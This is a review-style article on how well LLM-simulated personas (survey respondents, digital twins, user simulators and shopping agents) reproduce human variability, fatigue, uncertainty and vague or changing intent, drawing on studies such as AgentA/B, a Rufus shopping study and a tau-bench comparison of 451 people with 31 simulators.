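# Limits of LLM-simulated personas in modelling human variability, fatigue, uncertainty and unclear intent

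## What is a simulated persona, and what is it said to lack?

A simulated persona is a large language model (LLM) instructed to answer or act as a described person. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and it writes by doing so repeatedly. Given a description of a retired teacher and a survey question, it will write the kind of answer a retired teacher might give. Researchers and companies now use simulated personas in place of survey respondents, online shoppers, chatbot users, and patients in medical training.

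Simulated personas are attractive mostly because they are fast and cheap. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes commercial services that promise survey answers within minutes, at a fraction of the cost of fieldwork. Firms test products on simulated people, social scientists study opinion with them, and developers use them to train and grade AI assistants. Systematic errors in the simulated people may carry over to the product, the opinion estimate or the assistant.

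One suspected fault of simulated personas is that they vary less than real people do. People differ from one another and change from one week to the next. They get tired, feel unsure, lose patience, and often start a task without quite knowing what they want.

### From a description to an answer

In an invented example, the prompt consists of a profile, a situation and a request. The profile describes Dana, a 46-year-old night-shift nurse who rents a flat in Leeds and watches her spending. In the situation, her kettle has broken, she has just come off a twelve-hour shift, and she has an online shop open on her phone. The request is to say which of three kettles she buys and why. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and writes the continuation. Dana exists only in that text, so her night shift can affect her choice only as far as phrases about night shifts change the words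 the model predicts next.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, generates text. The model is a conditional probability distribution, $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, which gives the probability that each candidate next word (strictly a token, which may be only a piece of a word) follows the words so far. After "Can you come", the word "home" has a high probability and "bananas" a low one, and after "Can you eat" the order reverses. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Adding a profile to the text changes the probabilities of a whole answer, roughly as changing "come" to "eat" changes those of the next word.

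Prompts used in practice look much like Dana's. The one in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) tells the model to act as a particular survey participant, lists attributes such as age, religion, education and household income, and adds the person's answers to earlier questions where these exist. It also includes the instruction "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". This is a reasonable guard against bland answers, but it discourages hedging before the question is asked, and a real participant with no settled opinion would hedge.

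For Dana to use the shop, and not just answer a question about it, the model needs software that lets it act on the page repeatedly. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, built such a system for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to two random groups and compares what they do. In each round, a script reads the live page and reduces it to a structured list of products, prices, ratings and filters. The model receives that list together with the persona, the persona's current intention and a record of its actions so far. It then chooses one of five actions: search, open a product, apply a filter, buy, or stop. A second program carries out the action in a real browser, and the process repeats with the updated page, up to a limit of twenty actions. Dana might search for "kettle", filter by price, open the second result and buy it. The script leaves out advertisements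 and banners, so the simulated Dana never sees them, though they might have distracted a real shopper.

### Four kinds of simulated person

Dana stands for nobody in particular. Most personas in the research literature have a more definite origin and a more definite job.

A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term. They took thousands of real participants in American surveys, turned each one's demographic answers into a short first-person backstory ("I am a strong Republican", and so on), and had GPT-3 continue each backstory with an answer to a new question. The point was to repair a known skew: the people whose writing a model learns from are not a fair cross-section of voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, then

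$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B),$$

and the researcher takes $P(B)$, the mix of people, from a representative survey, leaving the model to supply only $P(V \mid B)$, the answers that people of each description would give. Everything then hangs on that second term, which ought to include the disagreement among people who share a description. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts the working assumption plainly: the usual procedure treats each call to the model as one random draw from the answers of people who fit the profile. Researchers use silicon samples to estimate opinion and to try out questionnaires before paying for real respondents. Argyle and colleagues were careful to add that their results did not imply that a model could simulate a specific individual.

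A *digital twin* is a persona built from one real person's answers or records, and its task, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it, is to answer new questions as that person would. Many twins draw on a data set described in *Twin-2K-500*, where Toubia (2025) reports asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and much else, which took each person about 2.4 hours. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, paste one person's answers from that set, around 128,000 characters, into the prompt for their twin. Market researchers want to ask a known customer's twin about products that do not exist yet. *Synthetic Personalities* still calls every twin a "lossy representation" by design, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

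*User simulators* converse with an AI assistant in place of a human user. The wider idea is older than chatbots and also covers search engines and recommenders. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) define a simulator as a function $\pi$ that takes the task $T$, the system $S$, information about the user $U$ and the interaction history $H$, and returns the user's next action. Developers use simulators to understand their users, generate training data and evaluate systems. Their great advantage for evaluation is repeatability, because a simulator can start afresh every time. People learn from a test and may tire of it, so each new round of a study needs new people.

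The last kind is the *web-browsing agent*, a persona run in a loop, as in the kettle example. Lu and colleagues generated 100,000 personas, drew 1,000 of them to match the ages, genders and incomes of online shoppers, and sent them to Amazon's website to try two versions of a filter panel. The 1,000 simulated sessions cost about $2,925, while they estimated that 1,000 human participants would cost $100,000. They propose the method as a pilot before a test on real customers, not as a substitute for one.

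### Where could differences come from?

If a hundred real night nurses, all 46 and renting in Leeds, each needed a kettle, they would not all buy the same one. This is between-person variation, usually measured by the standard deviation of the responses or, for a choice among options, the share of people who do not pick the most common one. Within-person variation is the change in one individual from one moment to the next. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, to 1,052 adults twice, two weeks apart. Only 79.5% of the answers matched. Some of the mismatches reflect a real change of mind and others carelessness or doubt about which box to tick, but the retest alone cannot separate them. A simulated twin that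 always gave a person's first answers would therefore be more consistent than that person.

A simulation has two obvious sources of variation. Changing the profile may change the answer, and so may changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its possible outputs. Researchers have to pick a temperature, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists this among four decisions that go into a silicon sample, along with the choice of model, the amount of demographic detail and the way of presenting the answer scale. At a higher temperature, ten runs of Dana might yield three different kettles, but those differences would not depend on anything that had happened to Dana. Raising the temperature only makes choices more random, so it does not reproduce fatigue, which pushes a person's choices in some direction.

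The choice of model matters because a base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to act as a helpful assistant. Nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this further training makes a model poorly suited to playing a user. It rewards complete, well-organised, unambiguous text, whereas real users type as little as they can and reveal their purpose gradually. Yet the predominant way to simulate a user is to prompt an assistant model to play one.

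### The claim

The limitations section of the AgentA/B preprint, which Lu and colleagues posted in April 2025, contains a clear early version of the complaint that simulated personas lack certain human states. They report that their agents did not adequately account for uncertainty, fatigue or emotional response, and that the agents behaved in a goal-driven way, without the full range of human variability or ambiguity of intent.

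Simulated personas are said to lack several different things. Emotional responses involve *affective states*, passing conditions such as frustration or anxiety that can alter a choice. Uncertainty is one of the *metacognitive states*, which make up a person's sense of their own thinking and include doubt, confidence and mental effort. Fatigue involves both kinds of state, since it dulls thinking and the tired person usually notices. *Intent ambiguity* means that the goal itself may be unstated, half-formed or liable to change. Variability is broader than any of these and could be missing even if all the others were present.

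The statement is the builders' own caution about their system, so it deserves weight, but it is not a measurement. Their case study counted actions, purchases and spending. The agents' sessions were much shorter than those of human customers, but none of the comparisons isolates tiredness or doubt. Some of the goal-driven behaviour also follows directly from the set-up, because each agent began with a written intention, such as "find a discounted Bluetooth speaker under $30", and many shoppers arrive with nothing so definite. However, the agents could revise their intentions as they went, and their software included a component that imitated a wandering mind by producing stray, exploratory thoughts. The paper's sample persona is Marcus, a freelance designer from Austin. His profile includes his taste in hooded sweatshirts and the fact that he often works late into the night, but not whether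 he is tired during the session.

Balog and Zhai (2025) similarly write in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that current LLMs imitate idealised reasoning, whereas humans reason under fatigue, limited memory and limited rationality. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) treats the absence of such limits as partly an advantage. It reports simulations of how trust, shared norms and social networks affect behaviour, and finds cause and effect easier to trace when short-term emotion and fatigue stay roughly constant, though this makes the simulations somewhat less realistic. Peng and colleagues are critical of digital twins, but still list among the attractions of LLMs that they "do not tire".

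There is fair agreement that simulated personas lack something, but disagreement over when it matters. A social scientist studying whether trust makes people cooperate may be glad to exclude tiredness, but a designer testing whether a checkout form wears people out needs to observe the tiredness that the simulation leaves out.

### Three things "representing a state" can mean

The claim that a persona "has" fatigue or doubt is hard to assess because it can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

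- **Voicing** the state. Asked how she feels, Dana says that she is shattered and cannot face reading another review. For a language model this is the easy part, since people have written a great deal about being tired.
- **Carrying it forward**, so that it changes later choices. Having said that she is shattered, Dana reads fewer reviews, takes the first tolerable kettle or gives up, and does so more readily on the tenth page than on the second.
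- **Matching people** in how often and how strongly it shows. Among a thousand simulated Danas, about as many abandon the purchase as among a thousand real ones, and after about as long.

A simulated persona can in principle carry a state forward. The loop returns the session record to the model at every step, so an early complaint can influence a later click. Balog and Zhai's notation, however, has no separate variable for tiredness. Either the designer writes it into $U$ and keeps it up to date, or the model has to infer it from $H$, the history so far, which it may not do. The review *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes agents that described themselves as extraverted and then behaved like introverts. Extraversion is a lasting trait, and a passing mood seems no more likely to carry over from what an agent says to what it does.

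Simulated users can express uncertainty, but only data from real people can show whether they do so at a realistic rate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty in conversations with an assistant. They appeared in 7.3% of real users' turns, 14.6% of turns by GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model playing the user, and 3.0% of turns by UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained specifically to write as users do. The count relied on matching words and phrases, so it cannot show whether the doubt affected what the simulated users did next.

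How closely a simulation must reproduce human frustration and fatigue depends on its purpose. A persona that only sounds frustrated may be good enough for teaching help-desk staff to recognise an angry customer. Testing a long checkout form requires personas whose frustration builds up and eventually makes them leave. Forecasting how many customers will leave also requires the right rate of leaving, though a simulator could match that rate by having personas quit at random, without simulating fatigue.

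## Do simulated shoppers pursue a goal more narrowly than real ones?

Some shopping is goal-directed, in which the shopper knows what she wants and each click brings her nearer to it. Much of it is exploratory. The shopper learns what exists and what it costs, changes her mind, and often leaves without buying anything. Dana, the night nurse with the broken kettle, might shop either way, and after a bad shift she might start with kettles and end up reading about air fryers. AgentA/B acknowledges that its simulated shoppers leaned towards goal-directed shopping, and its experiment on Amazon's website shows how strongly they did.

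### A thousand agents beside a million customers

The experiment concerned the panel of filters next to Amazon's search results. The existing panel lists every filter, while the new one drops any filter whose similarity to the shopper's search falls below 80%. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTA/B*, sent 500 agents to each version. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Amazon ran a parallel test on real customers, a million of whom saw the existing panel. These are the averages per session:

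| | Customers, existing panel | Agents, existing panel | Agents, new panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Product clicks | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Filter clicks | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

On the existing panel, customers searched four and a half times as often as the agents and opened nearly four times as many products, but the agents clicked more filters and bought more. Filter clicks made up about 2% of the customers' actions and nearly 10% of the agents'.

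Wang and colleagues call the purchase rates "similar" and the use of filters "comparable". "Similar" is hard to accept, because the rates differ by 19 points and the margin of error on a rate of 0.81 with 500 agents is about three and a half points. The new panel raised the agents' purchase rate by only two points, so the gap between agents and real customers was almost ten times the difference between the two designs being compared.

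The true gap may be wider. A customer can buy several things in one session, so at 0.62 purchases per session, fewer than 62% of customers may have bought something. In a separate set of Amazon sessions, discussed below, only 14% ended in a purchase.

Wang and colleagues describe the task conditions as identical, but only the agents began with a written errand, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being simulated from the effect of having an errand. The limit of twenty actions per agent also ruled out long sessions, although it can explain only a little of the difference because agents averaged six actions. The figures show that agents with an errand take a shorter path than Amazon's customers in general, but not whether they take a shorter path than customers with the same errands.

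### The one significant result

Wang and colleagues also asked whether agents could reveal which panel works better. They count 404 purchases with the existing panel and 414 with the new one, and report this as the only statistically significant difference between the two groups, with a chi-squared value of 5.51 and $p = 0.03$. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if both groups bought at the same rate. Here 818 of 1,000 agents bought, so the test expects 409 buyers and 91 non-buyers in each group of 500. All four observed counts miss their expected values by five:

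$$\chi^2 = \frac{5^2}{409} + \frac{5^2}{409} + \frac{5^2}{91} + \frac{5^2}{91} \approx 0.67$$

That corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.41, meaning that if the panel made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in five. A test statistic of 5.51 would require a gap of about 28 buyers, but the actual gap is ten.

If agents could buy several items each, the published test might have counted items instead of buyers. This seems unlikely because in both groups the average numbers of purchases and "stop" actions add up to one, which suggests that each session ended with one purchase or none. Treating purchases as a share of all actions does not reproduce the result either. It gives a chi-squared value of about 0.9, with a slightly lower share for the new panel. The printed figures are also inconsistent, since a chi-squared value of 5.51 corresponds to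 a $p$-value of 0.019, not 0.03. The published counts do not yield the reported result, which may come from an unpublished analysis.

The remaining differences are not significant by the team's own tests. Agents with the new panel took more actions ($p = 0.28$) and spent more ($60.99 against $55.14, $p = 0.69$). Wang and colleagues add that the changes ran in the same direction as in the human test, whose results they could not publish because of a privacy policy. When differences are this close to zero, their direction is largely due to chance, so agreement on direction is weak support. Amazon's later validation against 67 experiments, discussed in the section on remedies, is a stronger test, and it found exaggerated effects.

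### When the agents explored more

A fairer comparison gives people and agents the same tasks. For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to do two shopping tasks each with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. One task was to find the sharpest monitor for $400, and another was to find an outfit for a green-themed summer wedding for under $200. Participants put their choice in the cart without paying for it. The team then built a digital twin of each participant from survey answers, accounts of daily routines and shopping habits, and a shopping style inferred partly from the person's behaviour in the study. The twins repeated the tasks using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a low temperature (0.2).

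This time the agents seemed to explore more than people, but only inside the conversation with Rufus. On average, they clicked 1.9 products that Rufus recommended, against 1.2 for people, and followed up 0.78 suggested questions, against 0.13. Their messages totalled 218 characters per session, against 120, although their opening messages were only about half as long as people's. People were busier on the site as a whole, with 11.7 clicks per session against the agents' 5.6.

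A person and their twin chose the same product in 1.3% of cases, though Sun and colleagues also give the figure as about 2%. Exact agreement is a strict test in a shop that sells many near-identical monitors. For example, one participant picked an LG screen and the twin picked an MSI screen of the same resolution. Sun and colleagues also did not check how often participants would have repeated their own choices. The twins' choices were more like one another than people's were, with duplicates making up 45% of the twins' selections and 23% of people's.

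Sun and colleagues report that twins matched people's decisions to buy or not with an F1 score of 0.9, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a simulation predicts more of the real purchases and fewer that never happened. Every participant bought something, because the task told them to, so a program that always bought would have scored a perfect 1.

The two experiments suggest that people's browsing changed more between settings than the agents' did. Agents opened about two products in both, 1.87 in AgentA/B and 1.9 with Rufus. People opened about seven when they shopped for themselves, but clicked just over one recommendation when they shopped for a study. The two measures differ somewhat, since Rufus users could also open products elsewhere on the site, but the contrast is large. A plausible explanation is that customers spending their own money have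 more reason to look around than paid participants, who will never own the monitor and can take the first decent one. Nothing comparable changed the agents' effort, so they explored less than the customers and more than the study participants.

Click counts also don't show what a shopper is doing. An agent that opens a third monitor checks it against the same requirements as the first two, whereas a person may discover that she cares about the stand, drop the resolution requirement, search again, and then decide that her old screen will do. Human shopping includes changing requirements, aimless browsing and giving up, and an agent could match the average number of clicks without doing any of these.

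### Why a stated intention produces a direct path

AgentA/B and the Rufus study both used an agent program called UXAgent. The appendix to *UXAGENT* (2025) contains the instructions that the program's planning component sends to the model, so we can follow a simulated Dana from her intention to her purchase.

Suppose Dana's intention is "buy a kettle". Before she does anything, the program prompts the model for a plan listing the steps needed to achieve it. The instructions include sample plans for buying a jacket, which begin with a search and end at the checkout. Dana's plan will therefore most likely be to search for kettles, filter by price, look at a few products, add one to the cart and check out, so it includes a purchase before she has seen any kettles.

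When a page loads, the program turns it into written observations, which become the agent's memories. The model scores each memory by how closely it matches the original intention, and memories with higher scores are more likely to return to the prompt later. An unrelated item, such as an air fryer on special offer, scores low, and the agent's own stray thoughts presumably do too. Recent memories get extra weight, so a stray thought may still occasionally reach the prompt.

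At each step the model revises the plan and marks which item comes next. The instructions repeat four times in a row that it should always move this marker. A real Dana might read the same review twice, lose her place and start again. The simulated session ends in one of two main ways: she buys a kettle, or the model concludes that the goal is out of reach and closes the browser. The plan does not force a purchase. When the UXAgent team told 60 agents to "buy a jacket" in a test shop, 15 left without buying one. But in the simulation, leaving means the errand has failed. Real shoppers commonly leave because the doorbell rings, they get bored or they decide to sleep on it, and none of these reasons follows from the intention.

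The same instructions could also account for the agents' thoroughness with Rufus. They direct the model to replace a vague step, such as repeating the search until the right product turns up, with steps that each name a product to inspect. When Rufus displays a row of monitors, the agent would then inspect them one by one. The instructions also recommend short search terms, which may be why the twins' opening messages were so brief. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because none of these teams ran the same agents without the planning step.

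The planning component cannot be the only cause of this narrow focus, since the language model would tend toward it anyway. Texts that open with a person's goal usually go on to describe the person pursuing it, so the model tends to write that too. Training as an assistant strengthens the tendency by rewarding the model for finishing what the user asked for. Digital twins that answer surveys have the related problem of being too rational, which a later section describes.

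### Predicting a real customer's next click

A third experiment, reported in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), did not use UXAgent or its plans. The researchers collected 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 Amazon users who had agreed to have their data recorded. They showed a model the pages and actions of a real session up to some point and asked it for the customer's next action. An answer counted as correct only if it matched that action exactly, down to the words of a search or the particular product.

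The best model using only a prompt, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 17.26% after training on other sessions from the same collection. On a second data set, with 51 shoppers, the best prompted model scored 21.28% and the trained one 35.14%. These low scores are hard to interpret on their own because Lu and colleagues did not measure how high a score is possible. They point out that people make semi-random clicks and typing errors they would not repeat, so even a perfect simulation of a customer would often miss.

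Real customers searched 2.82 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they used a filter. The prompted models tended to keep their first search, apply too many filters and buy too often. In one session, a customer searched for "disney gift" and then "disney gift card". In another, the customer corrected "tee conector" to "tee connector". The trained model predicted both new searches. Claude instead went straight to a product in the first results, which is sensible if the aim is to finish an errand, since those results were good enough.

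Prompted models were poor at predicting whether a customer would buy or leave. Of the 31,865 sessions, 4,432 ended in a purchase and the rest ended when the customer closed the window. When asked for the final action, DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, predicted purchases with an F1 score of 20%. Always predicting a purchase would score about 24%, if the test sessions contained the same share of purchases as the whole collection. Training raised the models' F1 score to about 34%.

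Lu and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from how developers build and test web agents, since the standard benchmarks reward completed purchases and short paths. Their own prompt may also contribute. It asked the model to pretend to be a user "searching for a product to purchase" and presented closing the window as the option for someone dissatisfied with the results. Every simulated customer therefore intended to buy, though most of the real ones left without buying. The prompt also did not describe individual customers, so the experiment tests a model's general picture of shoppers more than its ability to play a particular person.

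DeepSeek-R1 and the Claude models in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. If Lu and colleagues are right about the cause, greater capability alone will not close the gap between simulated and real shoppers, because a better web agent is one that finishes more tasks in fewer steps.

Lu and colleagues think simulated shoppers may already be useful where only the broad pattern of behaviour has to be plausible, as in usability testing, but are not yet reliable enough for A/B testing, where small differences in behaviour can lead to the wrong conclusion. Their caution about A/B testing deserves particular weight because two of them, Yuxuan Lu and Dakuo Wang, also built AgentA/B. Both also worked on the Rufus study and UXAgent, so nearly all of this evidence about shoppers comes from one circle of researchers, though much of it is unfavourable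 to their own system.

### Searching a library

Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2024), an unconnected team, report a more favourable result for a different kind of search. *Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries* simulates users of online research libraries. It uses records of real searches to describe each user by reading depth, range of topics, preference for recent work and interest in other disciplines, and has GPT-3.5 summarise the user's interests from ten documents. Each agent also recorded its satisfaction and frustration, and consulted that record when deciding whether to continue.

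On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' queries scored 0.87 for word overlap with real users' queries, compared with 0.63 for the best of three simpler methods. The agents' decisions about whether to stop searching matched real users' decisions 84.14% of the time, more often than those of two older simulators. Zerhoudi and Granitzer conclude that the agents' behaviour is highly consistent with people's.

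Overlap in wording shows that an agent given a user's topic will search for it in similar terms, which is the goal-directed part of searching, but not whether the agent strays from the topic when a user would. When an agent stopped, the real user had also stopped 82.90% of the time, but the agents caught only 39.89% of the points at which real users gave up or finished. Overall agreement is still high because users continue at most decision points, so even a simulator that hardly ever stopped would agree with them most of the time. A simple rule based on fixed limits for frustration and satisfaction caught more of the real stopping points (52.09%) but raised more false alarms. Like simulated shoppers, the library agents tend to continue where people leave.

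Zerhoudi and Granitzer also trained a program that ranks search results, once on sessions from their agents and once on sessions from real users. The version trained on simulated sessions better predicted which documents people would prefer. This is useful for search engine builders who have few records to learn from, but it is poor evidence that the agents behave like people. Simulated sessions may make good training material partly because they are tidier than real ones, with fewer abandoned searches and idle clicks.

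The agents could search, open documents, refine a query and leave. The limitations Zerhoudi and Granitzer list for their system include that agents could not follow a chain of citations, ask a colleague or come across something by browsing the shelves.

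## Do simulated users make vague and changing requests as real users do?

People begin a search because they notice that their knowledge of something is incomplete or inconsistent. Around 1980, the information scientist Nicholas Belkin called this condition an "anomalous state of knowledge". To request exactly the document that would help, they would have to understand the gap so well that they would hardly need the document. So the first query is partly a guess, and searchers learn from the results what to ask next.

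Shoppers can be just as unsure about their own wishes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared two bets of about equal value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Someone with a settled preference would have ranked the bets the same way both times. Slovic and other researchers came to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, and that the form of the question affects the result. Dana, the nurse with the broken kettle, may have no opinion about noise until she reads a review complaining about it.

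People also leave out things they know well. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, asked 76 people to describe photographs so that an AI program could recreate them. Participants could look at each photograph for as long as they liked, and their descriptions had a median length of 74 words. They still omitted enough that an assistant could bring the result noticeably closer to the original by asking good questions. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people skip whatever seems obvious to them, although an assistant may see several reasonable readings. Some programmers also make vague or changing requests when they work with AI. The coding test in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) draws on a collection of real sessions whose user types include the "Vague Requester" and the "Mind Changer".

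If Dana forgets to mention her budget, she has a complete goal but has stated only part of it, and a simulator can imitate this by withholding a detail. If she hasn't yet thought about noise, her goal itself is incomplete, which is much harder to imitate.

### A finished goal before the first message

User simulators usually start with the complete goal. In tau-bench, a widely used test of AI customer-service assistants, the model that plays the customer first reads an instruction stating what the customer wants and on what conditions. Simulators that imitate real chats get goals taken from the finished conversation. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had an LLM read each real conversation to the end, summarise the user's goal and pass the summary to the simulator before its first message. The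 summary may therefore include a preference, such as wanting a table instead of an essay, that the real user discovered only halfway through.

Designers who want vague users therefore tell the simulator to withhold information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a simulated user whose goal is split into hidden units, each with its own trigger words. When the assistant asks which area the user would like to dine in, the simulator reveals "near University Avenue" and marks that unit as done. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests how assistants cope with changes of mind, and its test script inserts the change as a fixed message. Both designs are reasonable tests of an assistant, because it lacks the same information whether the user is hiding it or has not thought of it. But the simulated user never has to work out what it wants, because its goal and any changes to it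 are set in advance.

Two designs come closer to Belkin's searcher. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) filters what its simulated user knows, so she can state only the wants she has discovered so far. Early on, she may say that a picture does not feel right without being able to say why. The simulated shopper in *Beyond expert users* (2026) follows a record of preferences that the program updates as the assistant explains the products. In *DiscoverLLM*, though, the conversation uncovers a full tree of wants that exists from the beginning. Other teams train simulators to revise their goals, as in *MIMESIS* (2026). A later section covers their results.

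### The same errands for 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is the most thorough comparison of simulated and human customers. It uses all 165 tau-bench tasks, which cover airline bookings and online shopping. Three separate groups, totalling 451 people in the United States, worked through the same tasks, reading the customer's instructions from a side panel and typing to the assistant. Then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The comparison includes only the human conversations that passed an LLM judge's screening for adequate role-playing.

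To compare a simulator with people on one habit, the team used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ the human rate, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people (14.6% of messages against 7.3%), so its score for hedging is $2 \times 7.3 / (14.6 + 7.3) \times 100 = 66.7$. A simulator that hedged half as often as people would also score 66.7, so the score shows the size of a mismatch but not its direction. Because the score compares only averages, a simulator whose customers all hedge at the average rate would score 100 even if some real customers hedge constantly and others never do.

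The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores, each out of 100. Four of them average Dice coefficients for a group of habits: style of writing, amount of information, clarification, and reaction to errors. The fifth concerns outcomes. It sorts tasks into five bands of difficulty, measures how far the assistant's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people in each band, and subtracts the average difference from 100. The last score measures how closely the simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's. Here are some of the results, in which the human row compares the three groups of people with one another:

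| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |

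DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31. Its lowest score by far was for style, but it came fairly close to people on reactions. More capable models did not simulate users better, except to some extent among OpenAI's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash, though it is a much stronger model.

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than real people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's. People accused the assistant of being useless or unreasonable more often than the simulators did. GPT-4o more often proposed another approach when something went wrong, doing so in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's.

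Simulators also gave more details early. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant took eight turns, typing a name and a postcode, getting an error, typing a user ID, and answering "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same facts in complete sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

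The study measures front-loading by the share of a customer's words that fall in the first two messages. On a subset of 50 tasks, the share was 32% for people and 43% for GPT-5-mini. Shorter conversations raise this share regardless of what the customer reveals, so the measure probably overstates the difference somewhat. Information was one of the better categories for most simulators, which differed from people far more in style.

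### Asking the model to be vaguer

The team then tried to repair one simulator with a better prompt. On those 50 tasks, the new prompt told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. The first five rows are percentages:

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11 | 44 | 28 |
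| Words in the first two messages | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Hedging messages | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Emotional messages | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Messages that change approach | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and front-loading moved closer to the human figures. Hedging had almost matched the human rate before, and the request for uncertainty roughly doubled it. Emotional messages became rarer, although the prompt had asked for frustration. The gap in the assistant's success rates also widened, from 0.18 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The instruction to express uncertainty did not specify how often customers are uncertain, and the model evidently could not supply the right rate by itself. The team describes this as a small first experiment with one model, which does not prove that prompting must fail.

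*SpokenUS* (2026) reports a similar failure in spoken dialogue. The researchers told a small speech model to give at most one or two details per turn, such as a date or a district, but this had almost no effect. With or without the instruction, the model had given all its details within about five turns, whereas human speakers kept adding new ones throughout the conversation.

The tau-bench comparison reveals little about unclear intent, mainly because the human participants had a script too. They read the customer's errand from the panel, so the study shows how people pass on a goal that someone else has written for them. None of them had to work out what they wanted, and none stood to lose a real refund. The researchers acknowledge that role-playing differs from pursuing a genuine need. They add that their participants were mostly English-speaking Americans, that each task had only three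 human conversations, and that word-matching can count angry phrases unrelated to any error by the assistant.

### Do cooperative customers flatter the assistant?

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. It did worse with all four models that researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or people. The study attributes the lower rates to these models' trouble following complex instructions, because they also scored poorly on the index.

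*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* calls this an "easy mode", which is plausible because a customer who volunteers every detail and never loses patience gives the assistant less to do. But tau-bench counts a task as a success only if the shop's database ends in exactly the prescribed state. If a participant forgets the second item on the list, the task fails and the failure counts against the assistant. A real customer has no assigned list, so if she decides to return one item instead of two, the assistant hasn't failed.

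When the database check recorded a failure, 70.6% of the people who had held the conversation said the assistant had succeeded, compared with at most 67% when it recorded a success. The 63.6% success rate therefore measures how often conversations ended as the script prescribed, and is a poor guide to how many customers left satisfied.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the assistant. They then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see who was at fault. The user alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, while the assistant alone caused 24.5% and 48.9%. They attribute the human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. A developer who looked only at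 simulated failures would conclude that the assistant mostly needs to execute requests more accurately, and would miss that much of the trouble with people is working out what they are requesting.

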